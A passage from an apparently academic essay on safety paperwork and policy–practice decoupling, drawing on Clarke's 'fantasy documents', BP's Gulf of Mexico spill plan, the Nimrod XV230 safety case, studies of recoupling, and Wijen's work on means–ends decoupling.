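Clarke began to study such plans after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (2010) gives an example from the oil industry's Alaskan plans. Of 4,000 barrels spilled, skimming vessels were to collect 1,000 and crews were to recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, for a total of 62.5%. According to Clarke, no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered even 20%. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed,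 and applied them almost unchanged to a huge spill.

In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) thought its main contribution was to explain how such plans turn uncertainty into acceptable risk. An electricity company knows from experience how to cope with storms, so it plans for a reactor accident in a similar way. The plan looks like expert work because experts on storms wrote it, but nobody knows whether relief workers would stay at their posts near a damaged reactor or go home to look after their families.

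Clarke thinks fantasy documents emerge from conflicts between companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protesters, and are not simply invented by cynical executives. He allows that the people who promise safety may believe what they promise, which distinguishes a fantasy document from a fraudulent one. Clarke and Perrow suggested in their study of the Shoreham nuclear power station that learning is also harder when an organization plans without experience, because it has nothing to correct the plan against.

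A disaster should supply that experience, but Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that official disaster reports are often fantasy documents too. Authorities issue them to prove they have done something.

### BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico

BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), which was in force when the Deepwater Horizon exploded, became notorious for its mistakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* (2010) found that the plan included walruses and sea otters among the sensitive local wildlife, although neither lives near the Gulf. It also found that the plan listed a national wildlife expert who had died in 2005. The conservation group Oceana (2020) takes the animals as a sign that BP had copied parts of the plan from other documents.

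BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which don't live there. This error is better evidence about the government's approval than about whether the plan was a fantasy, since correcting the list would have stopped no more oil. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, by PEER, an American campaign group for public employees, suggests that no regulator had seriously read the plan. If officials missed such an obvious error, their approval was poor evidence that the harder technical claims were sound.

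Those claims were confident. For a pipeline break close to shore, BP gave a worst case of 28,033 barrels, an oddly exact figure given that the two models behind it agreed only to within 15%. Elsewhere in the plan, BP advised its staff to round off spill estimates so that nobody would mistake them for precise measurements. BP listed skimming equipment that could recover 81,877 barrels a day, and chemical dispersants that it assumed would be 90% effective. The skimming figure was a capacity, not a forecast, but a reader who compared it with the size of the spill could easily conclude that BP would have the oil out of the water within a day.

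BP's plan considered a large enough spill, but its claims about the response were fantasy. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) reports that the plan included a blowout from an exploratory well of up to 250,000 barrels a day, more than experts then thought was escaping from BP's well. BP had suggested that it could handle even that. Clarke, who admitted that he lacked the details, was therefore wrong about the size of the spill when he guessed in 2010 that BP had "never modeled anything close to a worst case". A regulator who reacts to such a plan by demanding a larger worst case may simply get a larger number with the same confident claims about the response.

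The actual spill released more than four million barrels. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) concluded that neither industry nor government had been prepared. It also concluded that booms, dispersants and skimmers, the same tools crews had used on the Exxon Valdez spill 21 years earlier, had limited effect. Only remotely operated vehicles could reach the wellhead, 5,000 feet down, according to the National Incident Commander's report. PEER had complained that the plan contained nothing on coping with a deepwater blowout.

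Clarke's concept therefore fits the central promise of BP's plan well. The difficulty was also knowable, and Clarke points to a 1979 blowout in the same gulf that spilled oil for nearly ten months.

### How a written plan can add danger

Guillén's main complaint about *Mission Improbable* was that Clarke never decided whether fantasy documents are merely useless or make disasters more likely. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) explains how they could make disasters more likely. The paper is theoretical, so it describes possible mechanisms and doesn't measure how often they operate.

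They start from the "enabling device", their term for a document that allows work to begin. Suppose a contractor may not dig a trench near a gas pipe until he has written a risk assessment. The assessment allows him to start whether or not it makes the digging safer. BP's plan had a similar role, since the company had to submit it before drilling.

Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a highly symbolic document like this can reduce safety in four ways, which the trench illustrates. First, the document becomes more speculative than functional, as when the contractor writes that the crew will find the pipe with a detector they don't own. Second, it makes assumptions look more real. The pipe's position comes from an old map, but the new drawing shows it as a crisp red line. Third, it satisfies people's need to solve a problem without solving it, so the foreman stops worrying once he has signed.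 Fourth, managers begin to manage the document instead of the danger, and ask in meetings whether the assessment is up to date rather than where the pipe is.

This adds danger only if someone behaves less carefully than they would have without the document. If the contractor would have dug in the same place without an assessment, the assessment was useless but harmless. The argument is strongest where a missing document would have stopped the work, or where a worried foreman would otherwise have dug a small hole by hand to look for the pipe.

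### When rituals are useful

A ritual can be poor evidence and still do some good. When the crew of a gas platform practise walking to the lifeboats, they learn the route and who counts heads, though not whether the wall will hold for an hour. A meeting before each shift can keep a hazard in people's minds after years without an accident. A written rule can give a junior worker grounds to stop a job that her manager wants to finish. Clarke accepts part of this. According to Guillén, Clarke describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

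These benefits depend on who takes part and whether they can act on what they notice. A drill coordinates the people who will have to act together, which a consultant writing an evacuation plan alone cannot do. If the crew find a blocked stairway and the supervisor has it cleared, the drill has improved the platform, but if he tells them to walk around it so the drill finishes on time, they learn that finishing on time matters more than fixing the hazard.

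People's attention can also shift from the hazard to the record. Risk & Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* asks under what conditions people become distracted by the "forensic" role of documents such as risk registers, their later use in holding someone to account. One warning sign would be a shift meeting where everyone signs the attendance sheet but nobody mentions a hazard that wasn't on last week's list.

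The defence also fails when an organization uses the ritual as evidence for something the ritual never tested. The lifeboat drill is valuable as practice, but it should carry no weight when an operator cites it in a safety case to show that the crew would survive an explosion.

BP's plan also had a part for coordinating the response, with lists of whom to call and a table for estimating the volume of oil from the colour of a slick. These could help in a spill of any size, and they were easy to check. The reporters found that the numbers for the offices handling stranded marine mammals in Louisiana and Florida were out of service, which anyone at BP or the regulator could have discovered by ringing them.

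## When the safety document and the work diverge

An emergency plan can list disconnected telephone numbers for years if nobody uses it between emergencies. Sociologists call the wider pattern policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a formal policy but doesn't follow it in daily work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained why sensible people might run an organization this way.

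### Why organizations shield work from their own rules

Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations often adopt departments, job titles and procedures because these make them look legitimate to outsiders, an argument central to institutional theory. Researchers had long assumed that the purpose of these structures was to coordinate work, but they kept finding that staff broke the rules and that managers' decisions were not carried out, which led Meyer and Rowan to their explanation. A No Smoking sign, for instance, protects a building's owner against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it.

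Such structures cause trouble when they interfere with the work. Suppose a gas company has promised its regulator that crews will stop a compressor before cleaning its filter, and promised its customers an uninterrupted supply. The filter clogs every week. The company could reject the rule and lose the regulator's approval, or follow it rigidly and lose the customers. It could admit that the rule doesn't suit the work, which would discredit the company, or promise to reform the rule, which would concede that the present one is unsound. Meyer and Rowan considered these four responses and thought each had serious drawbacks.

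The company can avoid the choice by keeping the rule and leaving the filter to its experienced fitters. The supervisor doesn't ask how they clean it, and nobody counts how often they do so with the compressor running. Meyer and Rowan found the same habits in hospitals, which they wrote set out to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

This arrangement lasts because people trust each other. The supervisor assumes the fitters know their job, and the regulator assumes a company with qualified staff does what it has promised. A surprise inspection would damage morale by suggesting that somebody doubted this, and it might uncover something embarrassing. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected such organizations to minimize inspection or turn it into a ceremony. They expected accrediting bodies and government agencies to cooperate, because they too find it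 easier to accept credentials at face value.

Meyer and Rowan insisted that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". Committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things run properly, and the fitters may have a safer method than the official one. For this reason, Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations perform worse overall.

Their prediction seems to conflict with Power's account, in which organizations undergo more and more audits. Both can be right if the audits don't examine the work itself. An auditor who confirms that the company has a compressor procedure and a training register learns nothing about what the fitters do. But this explanation makes the theory harder to refute, because it can accommodate both a shortage and a surplus of audits. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* argues instead that pressure to align policy with practice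 has made means–ends decoupling more common.

### When the theory predicts a gap

Meyer and Rowan did not expect decoupling in every organization. They placed organizations on a scale according to what their survival depends on, from manufacturers whose customers can judge the product and go elsewhere to organizations such as schools, which survive by having the structures society expects. A customer can inspect a car and sue if it is defective, but it is much harder to prove in court that a school has educated someone badly.

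The theory predicts decoupling when four conditions hold together:

- outsiders' support depends more on the organization's structures than on its results;
- outsiders cannot easily judge the results, or tell which methods produce them;
- the required procedures conflict with efficient work or with each other;
- nobody with the power to inspect the work has much wish to do so.

These conditions can change. According to Meyer and Rowan, American schools moved from offering specific training, which people judged by strict standards of efficiency, to offering vaguer services, which people judged by certification.

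Safety complicates the scale because a single organization can be at both ends of it. An air force quickly finds out whether its aircraft complete their missions, but it can't easily find out whether the chance of a fire is one in ten thousand flights or one in a million. If the theory applies to activities as well as to whole organizations, an air force might manage its flying closely and its safety documents loosely. Meyer and Rowan mentioned that a large defence contractor may get paid for following agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective.

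### Faking and muddling through

Decoupling is not always deliberate. In *Faking It or Muddling Through* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen studied 17 multinationals in seven industries to find out why some companies carry out their policies and others don't. They conducted 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions. They matched each company with one or two others of similar size in the same industry, so that each group had one company that carried out its social responsibility policies thoroughly and at least one that did so less well.

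The companies had all published ethical codes and reported on their social and environmental performance, but they differed in the targets they set, how they appraised managers and how they ran their operations. One food company had no environmental, health or safety targets, and only half of its units had a system for managing these matters.

Crilly and colleagues found deliberate faking where managers knew far more than outsiders about what the company did. They measured this gap in knowledge by comparing outsiders' scores for each company with those of a better-informed rating agency. In banking and food the outsiders were too generous, while in chemicals the public could look up a company's emissions. Whether managers exploited the outsiders' ignorance depended on how they saw their own interests. Executives at the food company with no targets valued social responsibility mainly as a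 way to reduce risks and costs. Executives at its more thorough rival saw it mainly as a source of new business, which gave them a reason to carry out the policy.

Muddling through happened where outsiders wanted incompatible things and local managers responded without central coordination. The outcome then depended on whether the managers agreed. Executives shared a view of what the company owed to society at the high-technology company that carried out its policies best, but not at the one that carried them out worst. That company's practices could differ from its policies without anyone deceiving anyone.

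Because the sample included companies that kept their promises, the study avoids the problem of looking only at failures, which weakens much of the research on audits and accidents. Its explanation is still incomplete, because Crilly and colleagues coded two mining and extraction companies identically on all four conditions they studied, yet one carried out its policies and the other didn't. Social responsibility codes are also easier to ignore than a safety case with legal force. The study's closest example to safety is a case it cites from the charity Christian Aid, about British American Tobacco labourers in Brazil and Kenya who lacked protective clothing despite the company's formal health and safety policies.

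### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary.

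Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft's manufacturers had introduced the responsible design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage had indeed disappeared, but the faults in the safety case were visible in the document itself, whatever started the fire.

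From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every type of military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

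BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards remained. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them.

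Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He also described the safety case as entirely outsourced to the manufacturer. This oversimplifies, because the ministry's own team assessed the remaining hazards and made one of the worst mistakes by classing H73 as "Tolerable".

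All this reflected a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the last of the three design flaws came with permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. By 2004 the aircraft had flown with all three flaws for only about 15 years.

### Does decoupling explain the Nimrod failure?

The ministry's team certainly had a policy that it did not carry out. Apart from the regulations, it failed to follow its own Safety Management Plan. But time pressure, lack of skill or confusion about who was responsible could also have produced a bad safety case, and each explains part of the record.

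Time pressure is the best explanation for the open hazards. Haddon-Cave's summary describes BAE Systems' work as rushed and badly planned, with corners cut. A team that cared only about producing a reassuring document would probably have closed the hazards on paper. The handover, on Haddon-Cave's account, was closer to what Crilly and colleagues call faking, since BAE Systems knew more than its customer and took advantage of that. The outsiders in their study often could not see inside a company, though, while the ministry's team could have discovered the open hazards by reading the reports it had paid for.

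Lack of skill can't explain why people signed reports they hadn't read. An engineer who doesn't know how to assess a fire hazard can still see that somebody has marked it "Open". Confused responsibility is a stronger alternative explanation, because QinetiQ never clarified its role, and each signatory could have supposed that another had done the checking. In a later speech to the oil and gas industry, published by Judiciary UK, Haddon-Cave described the ministry's organization and rules as having "Byzantine complexity". The sign-off fits Meyer and Rowan's account of good faith very well, and it fits confused responsibility almost as well. They may both be true, since people who trust each other are less likely to notice that nobody knows who is checking.

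The decision to class H73 as tolerable can be explained without decoupling, because a conscientious but inexperienced team could have made the same mistake. The ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the task with too little supervision, and Aerossurance lists a loss of technical skills among the review's main concerns.

Decoupling better explains the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. If everyone involved believed this, they needed a safety case only because the regulations demanded one, and Haddon-Cave found that the task had become essentially a paperwork exercise. This part of the story is closest to the good faith that Meyer and Rowan described, though here people had faith in an aircraft as well as in their colleagues. Their belief seems to have been sincere, so they were not faking, and they agreed with each other, so they were not muddling through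 in Crilly and colleagues' sense.

The strongest evidence for decoupling comes from RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based. According to Haddon-Cave, none of the operators or engineers there had any part in writing the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. A shortage of time might explain why the writers didn't consult them, but not why they could fly and repair the aircraft without the finished case. If their work had depended on it, they would have asked for a copy, even if someone was unsure whose job it was to send one.

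In the years before the accident, the part of the ministry that supported the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet, and the chapter of the review reproduced in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13* found that this conflict then became markedly worse. An explanation based on the cuts is compatible with one based on decoupling, because Meyer and Rowan thought that conflict between required procedures and efficiency was one cause of decoupling.

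If the team had only lacked resources, more money would have closed more hazards, but if the document was decoupled from the work, more money might just have produced a longer document. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants wrote military safety cases at excessive length to justify their invoices and give the reports a "thud factor", which is hard to explain by a shortage of time. His complaint was about military safety cases in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the Nimrod. In line with this criticism, he recommended that the armed forces write shorter cases themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

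### What to look for before an accident

The main objection to the theory is that decoupling is easy to find after a disaster. Nearly every organization departs from its documents somewhere, so an investigator will find a departure and may treat it as the cause. If military safety cases in general were badly written and cut off from the people who used the equipment, as Haddon-Cave argued, then so were the safety cases for equipment that never caught fire. The theory also makes it too easy to explain away contrary evidence. A supporter can cite staff ignoring a procedure as evidence of decoupling, and can still dismiss staff praise for it as the display of confidence that Meyer and Rowan predicted.

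To answer the objection, someone has to observe the gap while the system still appears safe. In 2005, a researcher could have asked the engineers at Kinloss whether they had seen the safety case and what they had done differently because of it. She could also have asked the people who signed it to name the most serious hazards still open. If the engineers had never heard of the safety case and the signatories couldn't name a hazard, she would have shown decoupling a year before the fire.

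People had raised such questions before the Nimrod accident. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began to report in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case started. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

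The researcher needs a second visit to distinguish decoupling from rival explanations. Suppose she tells the managers what she found, and they receive extra staff and a clear statement of who is responsible for each hazard. If the problem was lack of time or confusion about responsibility, the list of open hazards should be shorter six months later, and some maintenance work should have changed. If the managers have revised the document but the engineers are working exactly as before, decoupling is the better explanation. The test is imperfect because her attention may itself push practice towards the policy, a process called recoupling.

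She would also need to record whether each departure from the document makes the aircraft more or less safe. A mechanic who checks a leaking fuel coupling every day when the schedule requires monthly checks is not following the policy either, but he is making the aircraft safer. She would have to visit fleets with good safety records as well as bad ones. If engineers at the safest bases were just as unaware of their safety cases, decoupling would be real, but it would help a regulator very little in deciding which aircraft to ground.

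## When scrutiny forces practice to follow the document

A researcher who asked the engineers at Kinloss about their safety case might have led some of them to read it and change how they worked. This would be an example of recoupling, which means bringing practice into line with a formal policy that had been symbolic. Rewriting the policy to match what staff already do is not recoupling, although it is sometimes the better remedy.

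Policies rarely stay symbolic forever, because adopting one creates records and responsibilities that other people can use. The gas company that promised to stop its compressors before cleaning the filters has put that commitment in writing. It has probably also given somebody the job of updating the procedure, and the fitters have probably signed a form saying they have read it. Nothing happens as long as nobody compares these papers with the work. But a new supervisor could compare them in an afternoon, and she would then have a rule she could enforce without asking permission.

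### A principal who enforced the rules

Tim Hallett describes a similar case in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), based on two years observing an elementary school in an American city. The school had long accepted accountability in principle, while its teachers ran their classrooms largely as they liked. Then a new principal arrived with a mandate to put accountability into practice. She visited classrooms, expected teachers to follow common standards, and checked how they graded and disciplined pupils.

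The teachers called the result "turmoil". They had lost some independence, but Hallett thought the deeper trouble was that, without their old routines, they no longer knew what good teaching was or what they could expect from each other. They began to describe the years before the principal came as more orderly than they had seemed at the time, and some organized against her.

The new principal invented very little. The policy already existed, but now someone with authority over the teachers kept looking at their work. Meyer and Rowan had expected schools to avoid this kind of inspection because it would damage morale, and at this school it did. Hallett studied only one school, though, so he can't separate the effect of enforcing the rules from the effect of how this principal enforced them. A more tactful principal might have caused less turmoil, or might have stopped enforcing the rules.

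### Staff who believed in the procedure

Recoupling can also begin with the people an organization hires to keep up appearances. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), the organizational researcher András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency had adopted budgeting formulas that were supposed to determine who got money, but its leaders went on using their own judgement. To make a convincing show of using the formulas, the agency recruited people who could do the calculations.

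Many of the recruits the leaders had hired thought formulas really were the right way to set a budget. As these recruits grew in number and rose to senior positions, the agency began to use the procedure it had adopted for show.

Power's model of the audit trail also predicts that people will end up supporting a procedure that began as a formality, but for a different reason. In his model, individual employees gradually change their minds as they get used to keeping records. In the agency Tilcsik studied, much of the change came from hiring and promotion. To find out which process is at work, a company could check whether its longest-serving staff have changed their views. If only the newcomers support the procedure, recruitment is the better explanation, and the company may return to its old habits if they leave.

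A safety department could follow the same course. Suppose an operator hires three engineers to write a safety case that its managers regard as a formality. The engineers have to ask how the fire pumps work, and they may be the only employees who have read the whole argument. If one of them becomes the platform's manager ten years later, she will know which assumptions to check. This can't happen if the operator hires consultants who leave as soon as the regulator accepts the case.

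### Rankings that law schools could not ignore

*U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools every year, using measures such as reputation, students' test scores and how many graduates find jobs. No new principal or regulator made the schools take the rankings seriously, and many deans thought they were a poor guide to legal education. According to institutional theory, the schools should have been able to issue a polite statement and carry on as before.

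Sauder and Espeland's *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), which drew on interviews with law school staff, found that schools couldn't shield their practices from the rankings. A dean could hide a neglected policy from an accrediting body that visited every few years, but applicants, employers and former students would all see a fall of ten places in the published list. The magazine that published the rankings also had no reason to protect schools from embarrassment, whereas Meyer and Rowan had expected accreditors to help maintain confidence.

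Outside pressure was only part of the explanation. Sauder and Espeland also found that staff internalized the rankings, which they attributed to the anxiety the rankings caused, their appeal to administrators who hoped to manipulate them, and the resistance they provoked. Resistance helps a ranking take hold because a dean who wants to attack the formula has to study it, explain it to colleagues and follow its results every year, which leads the school to pay it a great deal of attention.

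Espeland (2016) later separated two mechanisms by which numbers change organizations. The first is reverse engineering, a strategic response in which administrators work backwards from the published score to find the inputs they can alter. Some law schools, for example, moved applicants with weaker test scores into part-time programmes that the magazine did not then count. The second is emotional attachment, which involves no strategy. People feel proud when their school rises and ashamed when it falls, even if they think the ranking is silly.

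The part-time programmes also show the limits of this kind of pressure. The law schools' response was more than symbolic, but they changed their practice to suit the measure. Moving a student from one programme to another doesn't make her a better lawyer. If a regulator ranked gas platforms by the percentage of hazards they had closed, some operators would repair more pipes, and others would split each repair into several entries to raise their percentage.

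### Which pressures reach a safety case

These studies suggest four ways in which a neglected document can start to govern the work: new staff who take it seriously, inspection with consequences, public comparison, and people's identification with the measure. Some of these are more likely than others to affect a safety case.

Public comparison is the weakest, because safety cases are long, technical and written for different installations, which makes them hard to rank. A major accident does draw public attention to a safety case, but usually only to that one company's and only for a short time.

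Inspection is stronger when it has consequences, but a single penalty may not be enough. Occidental's prosecution before the Piper Alpha disaster apparently wasn't. By contrast, the principal in Hallett's school was there every day, and the magazine ranked the law schools every year. The comparison suggests, but does not establish, that regular checks of the work matter more than the size of the punishment.

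A change of regulator can bring in new staff as well as new powers. An official who accepted a weak safety case has a reason not to reopen it, because she would be criticizing her own decision. Her successor at a new agency doesn't have that reason. But he may know less about the equipment, and if he can't judge whether a pump is adequate, he may insist on complete paperwork because he can judge that.

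Identification is the hardest to create deliberately. A manager may care about the safety case because her name is on it, which gives her a reason to make sure it looks right. If she cares because she helped to write it, she is more likely to know where it is wrong.

### British military aviation after Nimrod

After Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, the British government used several of these pressures at once. In April 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator that writes the rules for military flying, checks whether units and contractors follow them, and can restrict or withdraw its approval. The authority is part of the Ministry of Defence, so it isn't independent of the aircraft's owner, but it is separate from the teams that buy and support the aircraft. Those teams had been responsible for the Nimrod's safety case.

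The reform also introduced "duty holders", senior officers who are personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. The chain of duty holders usually runs from the head of the service down to the commander of an air station. Each must be satisfied that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. An officer who isn't satisfied must reduce the risk, refer it to a superior or stop the flying.

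This arrangement was meant to address the gap Haddon-Cave had found at Kinloss between the safety case and the people flying and repairing the aircraft. A station commander who has to answer for the risk of fire has a strong reason to ask for the safety case and find out whether his engineers agree with it. He may still ask his staff only for a reassuring summary, because the regulations can ensure he receives the document but can't make him think about it.

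It is hard to say how much safer the reform made military flying. Nobody can compare the same fleet before and after, because the RAF retired the Nimrod MR2, the type that caught fire, at the end of March 2010, just before the new authority began work. Fatal fires were also rare under the old system, so a few years without one would be weak evidence of improvement.

The RAF's grounding of its gliders is better evidence that documents now had consequences. In April 2014 it stopped flying the aircraft, which it used to train air cadets, because of concerns about their airworthiness, including how contractors had maintained them and recorded the work. Most of the fleet was still grounded in March 2016, when the defence minister Julian Brazier told Parliament that the RAF would recover at least 73 of its Viking gliders but no more than 15 of the motorized Vigilants. Cadets lost years of flying,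 and many volunteer gliding squadrons closed. The old system could also ground aircraft, so the case doesn't prove that the reform caused the decision. But it is very different from the handling of the Nimrod, which kept flying while its safety case listed hazards as open.

Whether the RAF was right to ground the gliders depends on what the missing records meant. An old wing repair may be sound even if nobody wrote down how it was done, but neither a pilot nor an auditor can tell it from a bad one unless someone inspects the wing. If the RAF's engineers used the pause to examine the gliders, they were gathering property evidence, and some of the delay was needed to find out whether the gliders were sound. Any time they spent only on completing old forms did not make the gliders safer.

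### What enforcement can restore or damage

The case for recoupling is strongest where a document describes a control that works but that people have stopped using. If crews test a fire alarm twice a year despite a rule requiring weekly tests, a dead alarm can go unnoticed for months. When the rule is enforced, they will find it within days. Enforcement also helps junior workers who wanted to follow the rule but didn't want to annoy their supervisors.

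The case against enforcing written procedures is that they are often a poor guide to the work. Trade unions have long used this in the "work-to-rule", in which employees put pressure on their employer by following every instruction exactly. The work slows down because it normally depends on employees' judgement. Suppose the gas company's fitters clean the compressor filter safely by switching to a bypass, while the official method involves stopping the compressor, and restarting it is the most dangerous step. A supervisor who enforces the official method will then expose the fitters to that danger every week.

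She may also stop hearing about it. Fitters who could once tell their supervisor openly that they used the bypass now have to hide it. They will sign the form to say they stopped the compressor, and the company will know less about the work than before. Hallett's teachers resisted openly, so the principal at least knew they disagreed.

The supervisor therefore needs to know why people depart from a rule before she enforces it. For example, Piper Alpha's fire pumps were on manual control on the night of the disaster because the crew switched them over whenever divers were in the water, in case the pumps started and sucked a diver towards the intakes. Keeping the pumps on automatic at all times would have protected the platform but endangered the divers. A 1983 audit had recommended using manual control only when divers were working close to the intakes, but Piper Alpha's managers did not adopt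 this narrower rule.

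## When full compliance does not bring safety

Piper Alpha's crew were following the platform's practice when they switched the fire pumps to manual. An auditor who checked only whether they followed that practice would have had nothing to report. Sociologists call it means–ends decoupling when an organization carries out a policy as written but the policy doesn't achieve its intended goal. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished this from policy–practice decoupling, in which staff don't carry out the policy.

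The gas platform with the blocked nozzles could have this problem without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the crew test the water curtain every month with the sprinklers off, as the procedure says. Nobody skips or falsifies a test, and an unannounced inspector sees all forty nozzles spraying. Yet the test can't show whether part of the wall would stay dry in a real fire, and stricter enforcement would only produce more tests of the same kind.

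Bromley and Powell expected this where organizations must monitor and evaluate work whose connection to its goal is unclear. They predicted that such organizations would become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core goals. On the platform, the operator might respond to a poor year by appointing a test coordinator and introducing a longer test form. The engineer who could have run both systems together might then spend the afternoon filling in the form.

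To detect means–ends decoupling, somebody has to test the link between the policy and the goal directly, for example by running the sprinklers during the nozzle test. Outcomes alone are not enough, because a sound policy can fail in an explosion larger than anyone could reasonably have planned for, and most platforms never have a major fire, whether or not their policies would work.

### Wijen's trade-off

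Enforcement can get people to follow good rules, but Wijen (2014) argued in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that it can also make means–ends decoupling worse. He wrote about voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, whose owners certify producers that meet social and environmental rules.

His argument starts from what he calls opacity. In an opaque field, observers struggle to see what producers do, work out which practices cause which results, and measure those results. Some producers break a standard's rules because they don't know what matters. Others copy the wrong neighbours, or realize that nobody can see them and avoid the expense of complying.

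The owner of the standard can deal with all of this. It can write concrete, uniform rules so that producers know what to do. It can teach them a single set of best practices, reward compliant producers with higher prices, and send auditors who can take the label away from those who cheat. Wijen's first proposition is that the more opaque the field, the less likely producers are to comply without such measures.

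But opacity also makes good rules hard to write. Social and environmental problems have many connected causes, so a rule that deals with one may create trouble elsewhere, which Wijen calls a "waterbed effect". His example is Fairtrade's ban on child labour. According to a report by critics of Fairtrade, many small farmers said that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and therefore the children's chances of going to school.

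Local conditions add to the difficulty. A farming method that works in a wet region may fail in a dry one, and a fixed fishing quota can be counterproductive when the fish migrate. A producer may know a better method for its own land but be unable to use it because the standard prescribes another. Wijen therefore concluded that the harder the owners of a standard push for compliance, the more likely they are to miss their goal. But if they allow more flexibility, they make it easier for producers to cheat.

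The same could happen offshore. Suppose a regulator requires every platform to test its water curtain with seawater once a month. The tests find blockages early on a platform with corrosion-resistant pipes, but on an older platform with plain steel pipes, the salt water left behind after each test adds to the rust that blocks the nozzles. The crew there would do better to test less often and rinse the pipes with fresh water, but testing less often would break the rule.

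Whether the firm rule is still worth having depends on how much worse the standard method is. Suppose that under a loose rule, crews on 60 of 100 platforms use a test designed for their own equipment, which finds 90% of serious faults, and the other 40 crews do nothing. If faults are spread evenly across the platforms, the crews find 54% of them. Under a firm rule, 95 crews carry out a standard test. If that test finds 70% of faults, the crews find 66.5% overall. If it finds only 50%, they find 47.5%, which is fewer than under the loose rule. The firm rule is an improvement only if the standard test finds more than about 57% of faults. The regulator can't tell from her compliance figures whether the firm rule has helped, because they rise from 60% to 95% either way.

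Wijen's paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often enforcement does more harm than good. Some of the studies he cites found that sustainability standards bring benefits, while others found little or no effect. He also expects the trade-off to be weaker in transparent fields such as athletics, where strict drug tests needn't undermine fair play.

Parts of a gas platform are fairly transparent in this sense. An engineer can measure the water pressure at a nozzle, so a regulator can set a minimum pressure and let each operator decide how to achieve it. It is much harder to measure whether managers listen to bad news. A regulator may require a monthly meeting instead, but managers can hold every meeting without listening to anyone. If Wijen is right, firm rules about management systems are riskier than firm rules about equipment.

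He proposes three ways to soften the trade-off. Rule makers can study a rule's side effects before writing it. In a very poor region, for instance, they might limit children's working hours and require employers to provide schooling instead of banning child labour. They can also select and train producers who share the standard's goals and so need fewer detailed rules. Finally, they can keep a few universal principles and add separate rules for different settings.

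British offshore law already does something like the last of these, since it applies one legal test of risk to every operator but requires each to write its own safety case. Because the safety cases differ, the regulator can't use one checklist for all of them, and needs assessors who understand the equipment well enough to disagree with the operator.

### Is it really decoupling?

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected to the term itself because they thought that using one word for two different things would confuse researchers. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, decoupling is a way to keep outsiders' approval. A company that uses an ineffective method has a different problem, which it must solve by improving its design or methods.

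They also saw a deeper conflict between the theories. Wijen treats a policy's goal as fixed, and the means can fail to achieve it. Meyer and Rowan's theory grew out of social constructionism, which holds that people create much of social reality through shared meanings. On that view, people often discover their goals by noticing what they have the means to do, so the goals keep changing.

This objection has less force for major accidents than for corporate responsibility. People can disagree about what a company owes to its suppliers' families, but everyone on a gas platform agrees that a fatal fire is bad. They still have to negotiate how small the chance of one should be and how much to spend on reducing it. An operator that can't meet its target may decide afterwards that a lower one was acceptable all along, and a researcher who takes the new target as fixed would overlook the failure.

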